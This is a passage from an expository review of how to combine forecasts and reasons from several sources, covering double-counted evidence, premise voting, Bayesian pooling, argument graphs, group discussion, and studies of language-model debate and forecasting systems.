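| 0.3 | 1.702 | 74.1% | 0.023 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 68.8% | 0.012 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 65.0% | 0 |

The formula for the effective number of judgments, which assumes normally distributed errors, gives similar weights for the two middle rows, 1.875 and 1.364.

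The last column shows how much worse a forecast is than the best possible one if it uses only the first report from each source. For example, suppose all six reports say "true" and the prior is 50%. Counting each source once gives a probability of 77.5%, which is correct if the overlap is 1. If the overlap is 0, the correct probability is 97.6%.

Shao and colleagues gave 2,976 such problems to four recent models, with all the information needed to calculate the answer, including the overlap. Each model answered once without further guidance and once with an instruction to use only each source's earliest report. The last two columns show how much the instruction reduced the Brier score, so positive figures are improvements.

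| Model | Answers without the instruction | Overlap 0 | Overlap 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Almost always exact | −0.044 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Almost always exact | −0.044 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Gave agreeing reports too much weight | −0.030 | +0.030 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Stayed too close to the prior | +0.014 | +0.003 |

Opus and Sol could already solve the problem without the instruction. With it, they gave the rule's answers instead of their own correct ones, and their performance fell to exactly the level the rule achieves.

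Haiku overcounted, as people did in the German experiment. When the overlap was 1, it gave three agreeing reports a weight of 2.9 instead of the correct 1, so a rule of counting each source once removed almost all of its error. But when the overlap was 0, Haiku's own answers were better than the rule's, and following the rule made them worse. The rule began to help somewhere between overlaps of 0.3 and 0.6.

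Luna improved without really following the instruction. It often repeated the prior regardless of the reports. The instruction moved some of its answers toward the evidence, but in the 415 problems with an overlap of 0 where the rule's answer differed from the prior, Luna gave the rule's answer only once. Its small gain at an overlap of 1 could be due to chance.

When the overlap was 0, the models that followed instructions most closely lost the most, and the model that followed them least closely gained. A developer who checked only whether the models followed instructions would therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion.

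### Recognizing a source and weighting it

An aggregator needs to know how much each further report adds, as well as whether the reports share a source. In the problem that Shao and colleagues built, the prompt always said which reports shared a source, but three agreeing reports could count for anything from one report to three, so knowing that they shared a source was not enough to choose the right weight.

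Plain copies should add no weight, and removing them before a model reads the evidence works better than asking it to discount them. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real articles into which they had inserted false claims. When phi4 saw only one article from each group of copies, it accepted 9% of the copied false claims, compared with 57% to 67% otherwise. The share of true claims it accepted also fell by 2.4 percentage points.

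To find copies for the program to remove, Metales and colleagues compared the names, dates and figures in the articles, because comparing the text had found none of the articles that a language model had reworded. A reworded copy usually keeps these details, while a second reporter finds new ones. This method caught 91% of the rewrites by the language model phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught just 17% of real articles that journalists had developed from a shared source, because the journalists had usually added names and figures.

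Those additions are also a reason not to delete such articles. *The Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to reviewing medical studies, recommends linking all the reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each, as Krishna and colleagues note. The grouping instruction that helped GPT-5.5 was similar, because the model still saw every paper but counted trials rather than papers.

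Better rules for weighting the reports also exist. In the problem with two sources, counting the majority of each source's three reports as one report worsens the score by 0.019 when the overlap is 0, less than half as much as using the earliest report does. Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models, without giving numbers, that copies add nothing, that different reports from one source may add something, and that they should avoid both overcounting and undercounting. This did almost no harm to any of the four models' scores at any overlap, but it improved Haiku's score by only 0.003 when the overlap was 1, a tenth of the improvement from counting each source once.

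Outside such experiments, nobody tells the aggregator the exact overlap. When Shao and colleagues described the overlap only in words, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 at an overlap of 0.3, still fairly close to the correct 1.70. They recommend that developers test an instruction on questions with known answers, comparing the same model's Brier scores with and without the instruction. The test doesn't require an estimate of the overlap, but its questions need to resemble the ones the model will face, since the instruction that helped Haiku with shared sources hurt it with separate ones.

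## Can reasons be combined by a fixed rule instead of conclusions?

An aggregator that knows everyone's reasons still has to turn them into one answer. It can weigh them using judgment, as a reader of several rationales would, or apply a predetermined rule to them. The simplest such rule is to vote on each reason separately and derive the conclusion from the results.

### Voting on premises

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a supplier owes damages. The supplier owes them if two premises are both true: the contract required delivery by 1 June, and the goods arrived after that date.

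| | Contract required delivery by 1 June | Goods arrived after 1 June | Supplier is liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the court's are not, because a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The supplier pays if the court votes on the premises and derives the verdict from them, but not if it votes only on the verdict.

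The problem extends beyond majority voting. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no rule for combining members' judgments can meet four attractive conditions at once, as Hedden recounts in *Reasons, Coherence, and Group Rationality*. Roughly, the rule should work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, give the group consistent opinions, treat all members equally, and treat all propositions in the same way. Premise voting gives up the last condition, because it counts votes on the premises but ignores the judges' opinions on the verdict.

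The more accurate kind of vote depends on the facts of the case and the size of the court. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 70% of the time, all errors are independent, and a judge votes for liability only if she accepts both premises. A majority of three judges will be right about any one premise 78.4% of the time. If the supplier is liable, voting on the premises gives the correct verdict only when the majority is right about both, which happens 61.5% of the time (0.784 × 0.784).

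| What is true | Right verdict when judges vote on the premises | Right verdict when judges vote on the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| Only one premise | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Neither premise | 95.3% | 97.7% |

Premise voting does better when the supplier is liable and worse when it is not. For a court of three, if each premise is as likely to be true as false, independently of the other, the two methods are almost equally accurate overall, at 80.7% and 80.9%. The discursive dilemma, where the two methods disagree, arises in only 6.6% of cases, and the premise vote is right in 49% of those.

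Larger courts should vote on the premises. With eleven judges, premise voting gives the right verdict 92.5% of the time, compared with 86.1% for voting on the verdict. A single judge recognizes a liable supplier only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Because this is just under half, adding judges makes a verdict vote more likely to find a liable supplier not liable. With an unlimited number of judges, a verdict vote would always find the supplier not liable and would be right 75% of the time, while a premise vote would approach 100%, as long as the judges' errors were independent.

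A court can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Suppose the contract required delivery by 1 June and the goods arrived on time, but the court finds that there was no deadline. It correctly clears the supplier, but may then wrongly dismiss the next claim under the same contract. In the example with three judges, both premise votes are right 61.5% of the time, while the verdict is right 80.7% of the time. About a fifth of the court's verdicts are correct but rest on at least one mistaken finding. Someone who checked only the verdicts would overestimate how well the court establishes facts.

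### Who chooses the premises?

Premise voting works only if the members agree on a list of premises and on how the premises determine the conclusion. In the contract case, the law supplies both. But the same three judges could instead use as premises whether the contract set a deadline and whether the supplier is liable. Majorities think that there was a deadline and that the supplier is not liable, so the group would conclude that the goods arrived on time, even though two of the three judges think they were late. Whoever chooses the list of premises can therefore change what the group concludes.

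Most forecasting questions have no such list. A firm can default because a lender refuses to renew a loan, a large customer leaves or an employee commits fraud, but it may also survive any of these. The reasons make default more or less likely without determining whether it happens.

The more premises a conclusion requires, the more likely a group is to get at least one wrong. If a conclusion requires five premises and all five are true, three judges who are each right 70% of the time will accept all five by majority vote only 30% of the time. The court would usually miss the conclusion even though it is fairly reliable on each premise.

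Premise voting can overrule a unanimous and correct group. Suppose a product can ship on Friday only if three parts are ready. Each of three engineers has inspected a different part, found it unfinished and assumed that the other two are fine. For each part, two of the three engineers think it is ready, so a premise vote implies that the product will ship, even though all three know that it won't. Hedden gives an abstract version of this case, in which each third of a group rejects a different premise. The vote fails because it gives an assumption about a part the same weight as an inspection of it.

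### Following the group's evidence

Hedden argues that the more basic mistake is to treat what a group should believe as a function of what its members believe. He argues that a group, like a person, should believe what its evidence supports. The engineers' evidence is three inspections that each found an unfinished part. Together they support the conclusion that no part is ready, though none of the engineers believes this.

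On this view, the discursive dilemma does not arise. Hedden assumes that evidence must be true, as many philosophers do, and true statements can't contradict one another. He also assumes that a body of evidence supports only one attitude to any claim. So the evidence can't support the deadline, the late delivery and the absence of liability together. A group that believes what its evidence supports will have consistent beliefs without needing a rule to enforce this.

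The view also explains why a group shouldn't always adopt a probability that all its members share. In another of Hedden's examples, someone draws an object at random from an urn with equal numbers of black cubes, white cubes, black balls and white balls. If two people both learn only that the object is black, each should give a 50% chance that it is a black cube, and so should the group. If one learns only that it is black and the other only that it is a cube, each should still say 50%, but together they have enough evidence to be certain that it is a black cube.

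That last step assumes that the group has all the evidence that any member has, which Hedden calls pooled evidence. Under one of the other definitions he considers, a group has only the evidence that its members have in common. The two people then share only the information that the object is black or a cube. Three of the four kinds of object fit that description, so they should give a black cube a probability of one third, whereas with pooled evidence they should be certain of it. Hedden does not choose between the definitions, but he is most sympathetic to the idea that a group's evidence depends partly on how the group is organized.

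Lara Buchak and Philip Pettit argued in 2015 that no theory of this kind could work for groups. In their view, a group has contact with the world only through its members, so its evidence is whatever a majority of them believe. But majority beliefs can contradict one another, as the court example shows. Hedden replies that a majority can believe something false, and that false beliefs aren't evidence. This answers the objection but makes the theory harder to use, because the members of a real group don't know which of their beliefs are false and so can't tell which count as evidence.

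Hedden accepts that a group often can't know exactly what its evidence is or what that evidence supports. He separates the question of what a group should believe from the question of which procedure will bring it closest to that belief. He writes that the second question is empirical, and that researchers have studied it far less for beliefs than for preferences. A voting rule that sometimes produces contradictions might still come closer to the right beliefs than one that is always consistent.

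This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't solve the aggregator's problem. The theory also assumes that evidence supports only one answer, which is disputed. If two sensible analysts can read the same accounts and arrive at 60% and 75%, the group still won't know which figure to use after pooling their evidence. Pooling evidence also doesn't check anyone's reasoning, as the two doctors did by working out a drug dose separately. Real groups need that check, even if an ideal reasoner wouldn't.

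### Counting each piece of evidence once

*Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (Babic, Gaba and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure called the evidence-first method for cases where members can compare their evidence item by item. It tracks how much evidence each person has as well as which conclusion that evidence supports.

In their opening example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin, and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both put the chance of heads on the next toss at about 30%. If they saw different tosses, the group has 33 heads in 110 tosses, and ten more heads in a row would raise its estimate only to 36%. The same ten heads would raise the estimate to 65% for a group that had seen only Beatrice's tosses. The average of Ahmed's and Beatrice's estimates is 30% in any case, and doesn't show how far the group should move when it learns something new.

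When evidence overlaps, the method subtracts the repeated items. In an example from Babic and colleagues, Netflix wants to hire someone to develop new series, and Ahmed and Beatrice must estimate the chance that the candidate's next show will succeed. Both start with no information, which the method represents as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. Each then learns about eight of the candidate's shows.

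| | Successes | Failures | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | 6 | 2 | 7/10 = 70% |
| Beatrice | 2 | 6 | 3/10 = 30% |
| Both lists added together | 8 | 8 | 9/18 = 50% |
| Both lists, each show counted once | 8 | 6 | 9/16 = 56% |

Two failures appear on both lists. Counting them once raises the estimate from 50% to 56%, because the shared evidence was all unfavourable. Averaging Ahmed's and Beatrice's estimates would give 50%, the same as counting the two failures twice.

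The method also shows that separate evidence need not make a group more confident of an event. Suppose two people each watch a different set of 1,000 draws from an urn, and each sees a white ball 100 times. Together they should still give the next ball a 10% chance of being white. The rule of multiplying odds, which Easwaran and colleagues defend, gives about 1%. Babic and colleagues explain that it ignores how much evidence lies behind each estimate. The rule fails here because both people have learned about the urn, not about the next ball in particular.

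Likewise, if the three analysts who each put the probability of default at 70% had simply studied different sets of comparable firms, their combined estimate would still be about 70%, but based on more evidence. An aggregator therefore needs to know what the reasons are about as well as whether they are separate.

Babic and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't share their evidence, and they propose using the method in those cases to limit the range of reasonable answers. Suppose two people each say 70% after seeing 7 successes and 3 failures. If they saw the same successes but different failures, the group has seen 7 successes and 6 failures, which gives 54%. If they saw the same failures but different successes, it has seen 14 successes and 3 failures, which gives 82%. (These figures leave out the imaginary cases.) The range excludes some answers, but it is wide, and it depends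 on a guess that both people have equal amounts of evidence.

A more serious limitation is that the method needs evidence in comparable units, such as tosses of a coin. Television shows aren't interchangeable in this way. If two shows failed because the same studio cut its budget, the method would count the budget cut twice, because the shows are separate items on the list. A credit report, a rumour and an interview with a supplier can't go into the tally at all until someone decides how many successes or failures each is worth.

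### Multiplying the odds by each reason

Bayes' rule can combine reasons of different kinds because it starts with the odds for similar events and multiplies them by each reason's likelihood ratio. Suppose 10% of comparable firms default, so the odds of default are 1 to 9. An analyst notices that a firm is paying its suppliers late. Late payment is three times as common among firms that will default (60%) as among those that won't (20%), so its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%.

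The suppliers have also begun to demand cash in advance. Suppliers do this to 60% of the firms that will default and 20% of the firms that won't, so on its own this sign is also three times as common among firms that will default. Multiplying by 3 again would give odds of 9 to 9, or a probability of 50%, but suppliers often demand cash because a firm has paid late. Suppose that, among late payers, suppliers demand cash from 90% of the firms that will default and 75% of the firms that won't. Once the analyst has counted the late payments, the demand for cash multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.75, or 1.2. This gives odds of 3.6 to 9, or a probability of 29%.

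The exact rule is therefore

posterior odds = prior odds × factor for the first reason × factor for the second, given the first × …

This rule doesn't require independent reasons. A fully redundant reason gets a factor of 1, and a partly redundant one gets a factor between 1 and what it would get if it were independent. Ignoring the overlap gave 50%, while merging the two reasons into one would have given 25%, much closer to the correct 29%. But someone still has to estimate each factor given all the reasons already counted, and the rule doesn't help with that.

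### AuditForecast

Cao, Du and colleagues (2026, *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*) built AuditForecast, a system that makes a language model follow a simpler version of this rule. The model first finds a base probability, using a statistical model where one fits the question. It then searches for further factors, gives each one a multiplier and calculates the result.

Each factor has to pass a scope check, which tests whether the base probability already takes it into account, and an independence check, which tests whether it shares a cause with another factor on the list. If a factor shares a cause with another, the model has to revise, merge or discard it. The model then multiplies the remaining factors as if they were conditionally independent.

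In one example, the model forecast whether Apple's shares would close above $300 on 19 May 2026. It calculated a base probability of 23.6% from an overnight price of $296.71 and the usual size of daily movements. It then applied three factors: 0.85 because stock-index futures had fallen overnight, 0.78 because the shares had repeatedly risen above $300 and fallen back, and 1.12 for Apple's strong recent results. The final forecast was 19%, and the shares did not close above $300. Three research agents that weighed the evidence in prose had forecast 43%, 45% and 75%.

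The example also shows how hard the scope check can be. The model recorded the fall in futures at about 12:07 a.m. and took Apple's share price an hour later, when it was already 0.4% below the previous day's close. The bad news in the futures market had probably affected that price, so the factor of 0.85 may have counted some of the news a second time. Without that factor, the forecast would have been 21%. Cao and colleagues present the example as a success, but readers can see the possible mistake because they published the calculation, which is an advantage over a forecast in prose.

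Cao and colleagues tested the system on open questions due to be settled within a week. With GPT-5.4, AuditForecast had a Brier score of 0.1225 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The same model scored 0.1342 when it searched and reasoned in its usual way, and the market's own prices scored 0.1494. On Kalshi, another prediction market, the scores were 0.0870, 0.1028 and 0.1060, in the same order. With the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, the system again beat ordinary prompting on Kalshi but did not beat the market.

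Most of this accuracy seems to come from the base probability. On 369 questions about whether a price or similar figure would cross a threshold, the base probability alone scored 0.0980, and the added factors improved this only to 0.0938. A model asked to list and weight its evidence without a base probability did worse. It nearly always started from 50% and added or subtracted points, and it scored 0.1241 on a smaller set of Polymarket questions, compared with 0.1151 for AuditForecast.

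### Can a model judge independence?

Cao and colleagues removed or replaced the system's parts one at a time to see what each contributed, running GPT-5.4 on 37 Polymarket events.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 0.0764 |
| Without the scope check | 0.0817 |
| Without the independence check | 0.0824 |
| Factors weighed in prose instead of multiplied | 0.0815 |
| Factors added to the probability instead of multiplying the odds | 0.0807 |

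The full system did best, but the differences are tiny for a sample of 37 events. The events may also overlap. Cao and colleagues mention that news about a ceasefire with Iran drove a broad rise in share prices on 22 April, so a dozen forecasts about different shares on that day would partly test the same thing.

They also looked separately at the 43% of events where the independence check had led the model to merge factors. On these events, the model kept an average of 1.12 factors with the check and 2.62 without it. The Brier score was 0.088 with the check and 0.104 without it, which is enough to account for the whole difference in the table. However, the extra factors raised the average shift in log odds only from 0.153 to 0.244, a difference of about two percentage points when starting from 50%. A shift this small could worsen the Brier score by 0.016 only if it nearly always went in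 the wrong direction. Some of the difference in scores probably came from variation between runs, since repeated forecasts of the same question typically differed by about four points.

The more direct evidence comes from two other language models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8, which looked for factors with a common cause. Both found a double-counting rate of 12.7% without the check. With the check, GPT-5.6 found a rate of 5.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 found 8.7%.

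These rates don't show that GPT-5.4 can recognize independence. A forecast with a single factor can't count anything twice, so deleting factors at random would also reduce double counting. A fairer test would compare the check with random deletion of the same number of factors. The judges are also language models, so they may miss the same connections as the forecaster. In experiments by Krishna and colleagues, GPT-5.5 could tell which of two medical papers came from the same trial but still counted that paper as independent corroboration.

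The instruction is only a substitute for checking conditional independence. Factors with different causes can still be dependent once the outcome is fixed, as with the two houses of parliament that had to pass matching bills. Factors that share a cause, such as late payments and demands for cash, can still each add some information. Merging them is a reasonable approximation if they overlap a lot, but it discards useful information if they overlap only a little.

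A language model also reviewed the multipliers on questions about share prices after the outcomes were known. It rated 73% of them as pointing in the right direction and 66% as about the right size, and it rated far more as overstated than understated. Hindsight is a poor test of a single multiplier, though, because falling futures can be a good reason to lower a forecast even on a day when the shares go up. To check a multiplier of 0.85, someone would have to collect many similar cases and see how often the event happened.

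### Argument graphs

An argument graph can include an objection to a particular factor, which a simple list of factors has no place for. Each argument is a point in a diagram, with arrows to the arguments it supports or attacks, and a formula calculates each argument's strength, taking the others into account. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) applies this approach to forecasting.

Under one common formula, each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1. If its supporters have strengths v₁, v₂ and so on, their combined support is

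1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

The formula combines the attackers in the same way. If the combined support is greater than the combined attack, the argument's strength rises from its starting value toward 1, covering a fraction of the remaining distance equal to the difference between support and attack. If the attack is greater, the strength falls toward 0 by the same rule.

Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with a strength of 0.5. The claim rises to 0.75. If someone adds a copy of that argument, the combined support becomes 1 − 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.75, and the claim rises to 0.875. With ten copies, it exceeds 0.999. Under a formula like this, anyone can raise a claim's score by repeating an argument for it.

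The formula 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂) makes sense if an argument's strength is the probability that it is sound and the two arguments are independent. It then gives the probability that at least one of them is sound. Two copies of an argument with strength 0.5 are sound or unsound together, so the probability that at least one is sound stays at 0.5. If two different arguments of that strength overlap, with a correlation of 0.5 between their soundness, the probability is 0.625. The graph therefore needs this correlation as an input, in addition to a strength for each argument.

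Merging duplicates before applying the formula would solve the problem for exact copies. Programs that match arguments by their wording or main idea could do this, but they would miss different arguments that share a source.

Drawing the shared source in the graph doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a credit report with a strength of 0.5 supports two arguments that start at 0 and depend on it entirely. Each argument then has a strength of 0.5. Both support the claim that the firm will default, and the claim again rises from 0.5 to 0.875. The graph shows that both arguments depend on one report, but the formula calculates the claim's strength only from the arguments directly connected to it, so it counts them as two separate reasons.

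The correct calculation treats the cases where the report is sound and unsound separately. If the report is sound, both arguments have full strength and the claim's strength rises to 1. If it is unsound, neither argument has any strength and the claim's strength stays at 0.5. Since the two cases are equally likely, the claim's strength should be 0.75, the same as with one argument. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of shared sources, but the calculation would be fairly easy for a small graph.

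### Many weak arguments or one strong one

People who design these formulas also have to decide whether several weak arguments should outweigh one strong argument. Suppose a claim starts at 0.5 and has three supporters, each with a strength of 0.4, and one attacker with a strength of 0.7. The common formula puts the combined support at 0.784, so the claim rises to 0.54. A formula that counts only the strongest argument on each side compares 0.4 with 0.7, so the claim falls to 0.35.

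If the three supporters are independent, the first formula is better, because the second discards two of them. If they are three versions of one argument, the second is right. Choosing between the formulas is the same as choosing whether to add or average the analysts' log odds. Both choices depend on whether the reasons are independent, and that information is missing.

The usual case for relying on many weak arguments is that together they can still be persuasive if one fails, whereas one hidden flaw can destroy a single strong argument. But this advantage also depends on the arguments having separate flaws. An advocate who searches only for supporting points will find several for almost any claim, so the number found may depend more on the search than on whether the claim is true.

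A shared assumption can also limit how much evidence a collection of weak arguments provides. Suppose every argument would look convincing if a claim were true. If the claim is false, there is a 10% chance that a shared assumption is wrong in a way that makes them all look convincing anyway. In the other 90% of cases, each looks convincing half the time, independently of the others. A single convincing argument then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.55, or about 1.8.

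Multiplying the ratios of five such arguments would raise the probability of the claim from 50% to 95%. The correct figure is 89%, because all five would look convincing 12.8% of the time if the claim were false. With ten arguments, multiplication gives 99.7%, but the correct figure is 90.8%. A single independent argument with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise the probability slightly more than all ten do, to 90.9%.

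## Do groups that exchange reasons judge better than groups that vote?

Discussion lets members hear one another's reasons and change their minds before anyone combines their judgments. It can reveal that several members rely on the same source, and it can spread a fact that only one member knew. It also makes their final judgments depend on one another, so agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement before it.

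### What discussion can repair and what it can damage

Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Deliberation and the Wisdom of Crowds*, treat discussion as a way for members to share evidence. They find that a vote without discussion overcounts evidence that many members have, gives well-informed and poorly informed members equal weight, and misses evidence that is informative only in combination, as with the two houses of parliament. Discussion usually reduces these faults.

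For example, five analysts vote on whether a firm will default, starting from even odds. All five have read a rating report with a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of default. Two of them have each found a separate fact with a ratio of 1/5. The three who know only the report vote "default", and the other two, whose odds are 3 to 5, vote against it, so default wins three to two. If the two describe what they found, everyone's odds become 3 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.12, and all five put the chance of default at 11%.

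Dietrich and Spiekermann also identify exceptions in which discussion makes the majority less accurate, always because it worsens the overcounting of widespread evidence. Suppose instead that each of five analysts knows a different fact. Three facts favour default with a ratio of 2 each, and the other two have ratios of 1/2 and 1/3. Together they give odds of 4 to 3, or a 57% chance of default. The group would vote for default by three to two without discussion, and unanimously if everyone shared their facts. But if only the analyst with the strongest fact, the one with a ratio of 1/3, speaks, the three who favoured default multiply their odds of 2 by 1/3 and arrive at 40%. The group then votes unanimously against default, although its combined evidence still favours it.

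Members can also find mistakes in each other's reasoning, which may help even if they all have the same sources.

### Hidden profiles

Social psychologists have tested discussion where it could help most, in tasks called hidden profiles. The full evidence makes the best choice obvious, but the experimenters divide it among the group's members so that most initially prefer another option. Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the classic experiment in 1985, with groups of four students choosing among three candidates for student president. When every member received all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. Only 24% did when the experimenters divided the information about his good qualities among the members, so that most initially preferred the same weaker rival.

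One reason is that more people can mention a widely known fact. If each person who knows a fact has a 40% chance of mentioning it, a fact known to all four members comes up 87% of the time (1 − 0.6⁴), while a fact known to only one comes up 40% of the time. Members then repeat what others already knew, and people who neglect correlation may take the repetition as further support.

Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies in a 2012 meta-analysis, *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups that mentioned more of their members' unique information made better decisions.

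These experiments show that people who hold different evidence and are free to discuss it often fail to exchange it. They do not show that voting is better. A vote before the discussion would usually have picked the wrong candidate too, because most members already preferred him.

### Exchanging numbers and exchanging reasons

The Delphi method gives discussion more structure. Forecasters answer anonymously, receive a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. Gene Rowe and George Wright compared versions of it in 1996. People who received the others' reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received only statistics, but their changes were more likely to be improvements. In a 1974 test by Roger Best, giving forecasters reasons as well as the group's median and range significantly improved accuracy on one of two questions. This evidence is thin, but the benefit makes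 sense because forecasters can't learn what the others know from numbers alone.

Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found a larger benefit from open discussion in *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (2018). They asked an audience of 5,180 people in Buenos Aires for numerical estimates, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone and then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of initial answers.

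Four groups contain only twenty people, so the advantage can't have come from consulting more people. Averaging can't remove the error that thousands of separate guesses share, but discussion can reduce it if, for instance, someone works out the height from the number of floors and convinces the others. Because the groups did not talk to each other, averaging their answers could still cancel some of the mistakes that arose from discussion within a single group.

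### Can readers recognize good reasons?

Discussion improves judgments only if good reasons persuade people more than bad ones do. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, examined 55,463 rationales from a 2011–2015 geopolitical forecasting tournament. GPT-4o scored each rationale for sixty patterns, such as the use of statistics or signs of confirmation bias, and a statistical model combined these into a single score.

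This score had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured against other recent forecasts on the same question, and 0.51 with forecasters' average accuracy over a season. The first figure was bound to be lower because chance affects single outcomes much more than averages. Forecasts did better when the rationale supported the stated probability, and worse when the forecaster showed extreme confidence or oversimplified. The scores were better at identifying weak forecasts than the best ones. Since bad forecasts hardly affect the group's median, selecting forecasts by the score of their own rationales did little to improve it.

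In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 of these rationales for usefulness. Their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the text score on the same rationales. These forecasters preferred longer rationales. The square root of the word count correlated at 0.62 with their ratings but hardly at all with accuracy.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the readers, who saw only the rationale, while GPT-4o also saw the probability and could tell whether the two matched. A second forecasting study included 42,809 rationales about events after GPT-4o's training data ended. In that study, readers' helpfulness ratings correlated with accuracy at 0.19, slightly better than the text score's 0.16. People can therefore recognize some good reasoning, but not much from a single rationale. Neither measure shows whether a good rationale repeats a reason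 the group has already heard.

### Debate among copies of one model

Developers often have several copies of a language model debate a question. Each copy, or agent, first answers alone, then reads the others' responses and answers again. The group's answer is the majority answer after the last round. Because a debate ends in a vote, a fair test has to compare its result with a vote on the first answers.

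*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with voting, using five agents on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, medicine and common sense. The table gives average accuracy, and the debate figures use the best of nine formats for each model.

| Model | One agent | Best debate format | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

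Voting's higher average with Qwen came entirely from the two sets of mathematical questions. On simple arithmetic, the vote was right 99% of the time and the debate 76%. On the other five sets, the same debate format averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%. With Llama, voting did better on six of the seven sets.

Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of debate in which expected accuracy never changes. Suppose each of five agents has an urn with three marbles for the right answer and two for the wrong one. Each agent draws a marble to choose its answer, so it is right 60% of the time. After seeing all five answers, including its own, it adds a matching marble to its urn for each. On average, three of the five answers are right, so the urn then has six right marbles out of ten, which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, each agent's accuracy rises to 70%, and if only two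 are right, it falls to 50%. These gains and losses cancel out over many questions.

In this example, debate makes the majority vote slightly less accurate, even though the individual agents do not get worse. A majority of five independent agents is right 68.3% of the time. This falls to 66.7% after one round of debate, because a lucky or unlucky first round moves all five agents in the same direction.

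The model assumes that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive, which rules out the main way reasons could help. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents only count answers, but doesn't establish that they do so. In the experiments, though, the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, so their arguments don't seem to have moved them much towards the right answers. Choi and colleagues raised the average for Qwen's debates from 73.3% to 76.3% by having agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, but this was still just below the average for an immediate vote.

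### Agreement without new evidence

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of reading other agents' responses from the effect of having more time to think. They gave three copies of a model the same question for three more rounds. Each copy read the others' responses in the debate condition and saw only its own in the reflection condition. They used three small models and analysed multiple-choice questions with known answers.

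| Model | Accuracy, debate minus first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.5 points | +7.4 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.2 points | +3.6 points |

The gain for Llama could be due to chance. The debates also used twelve responses per question, while the first vote used only three, so a vote among twelve separate responses would be a fairer comparison.

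Groups that began with a two-to-one split and ended in agreement settled on the initial majority's answer 73% to 83% of the time. Batra and colleagues also ran longer debates and applied the formula for the effective number of judgments to the agents' right and wrong answers. On questions where the agents had initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with between 1.70 and 2.10 after twelve rounds of reflection.

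A group can lose this independence without losing information. Three analysts who pooled all their evidence perfectly would also give identical answers, and would count as one voter by this measure. The debating models were slightly more accurate after debate than in their first vote. But their matching answers no longer confirm each other independently, and unanimous mistakes become more common.

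Rationales from later rounds also call for caution. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers, after the agents had read the others' responses but before they had written any reasoning. Forced to answer at that point, Qwen gave its eventual answer 65% of the time, compared with 22% for changes during reflection. The reasons it then wrote often elaborated a choice it had already made. The other agents' arguments still mattered, because their reasoning without the final answer influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answer without the reasoning. An aggregator that counted the new rationale as a further reason would often be double-counting the argument that had persuaded the agent.

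### Giving agents different documents

If copies of a model gain little from exchanging the same information, a developer can give them different information. Li, Tao and colleagues did this in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026), using 375 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, each with up to 30 documents. Three agents running GPT-5.4-mini all received the most relevant half of the documents. The program divided the rest among them, so when a question had 30 documents, each agent read 20, including five that the other two did not receive. The agents made forecasts, read one another's probabilities and rationales, and forecast again. The final forecast averaged their log odds, giving more weight to confident agents.

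| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.178 |
| Private documents assigned at random | 0.188 |
| All documents given to everyone | 0.193 |
| A third round of forecasts | 0.196 |
| No exchange between agents | 0.206 |
| Exchange of probabilities without rationales | 0.211 |

An ordinary debate in which every agent had all the documents scored 0.202, and a single agent with all of them scored 0.201.

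Exchanging rationales seems to have made the largest difference. Agents that saw only each other's probabilities did slightly worse than agents that saw nothing. Li and colleagues argue that this was inevitable, because information about the outcome can only shrink when agents share just their probabilities. That argument fails if the agents have different documents, because each probability then reflects some evidence that the others haven't seen. The agents evidently didn't use that information.

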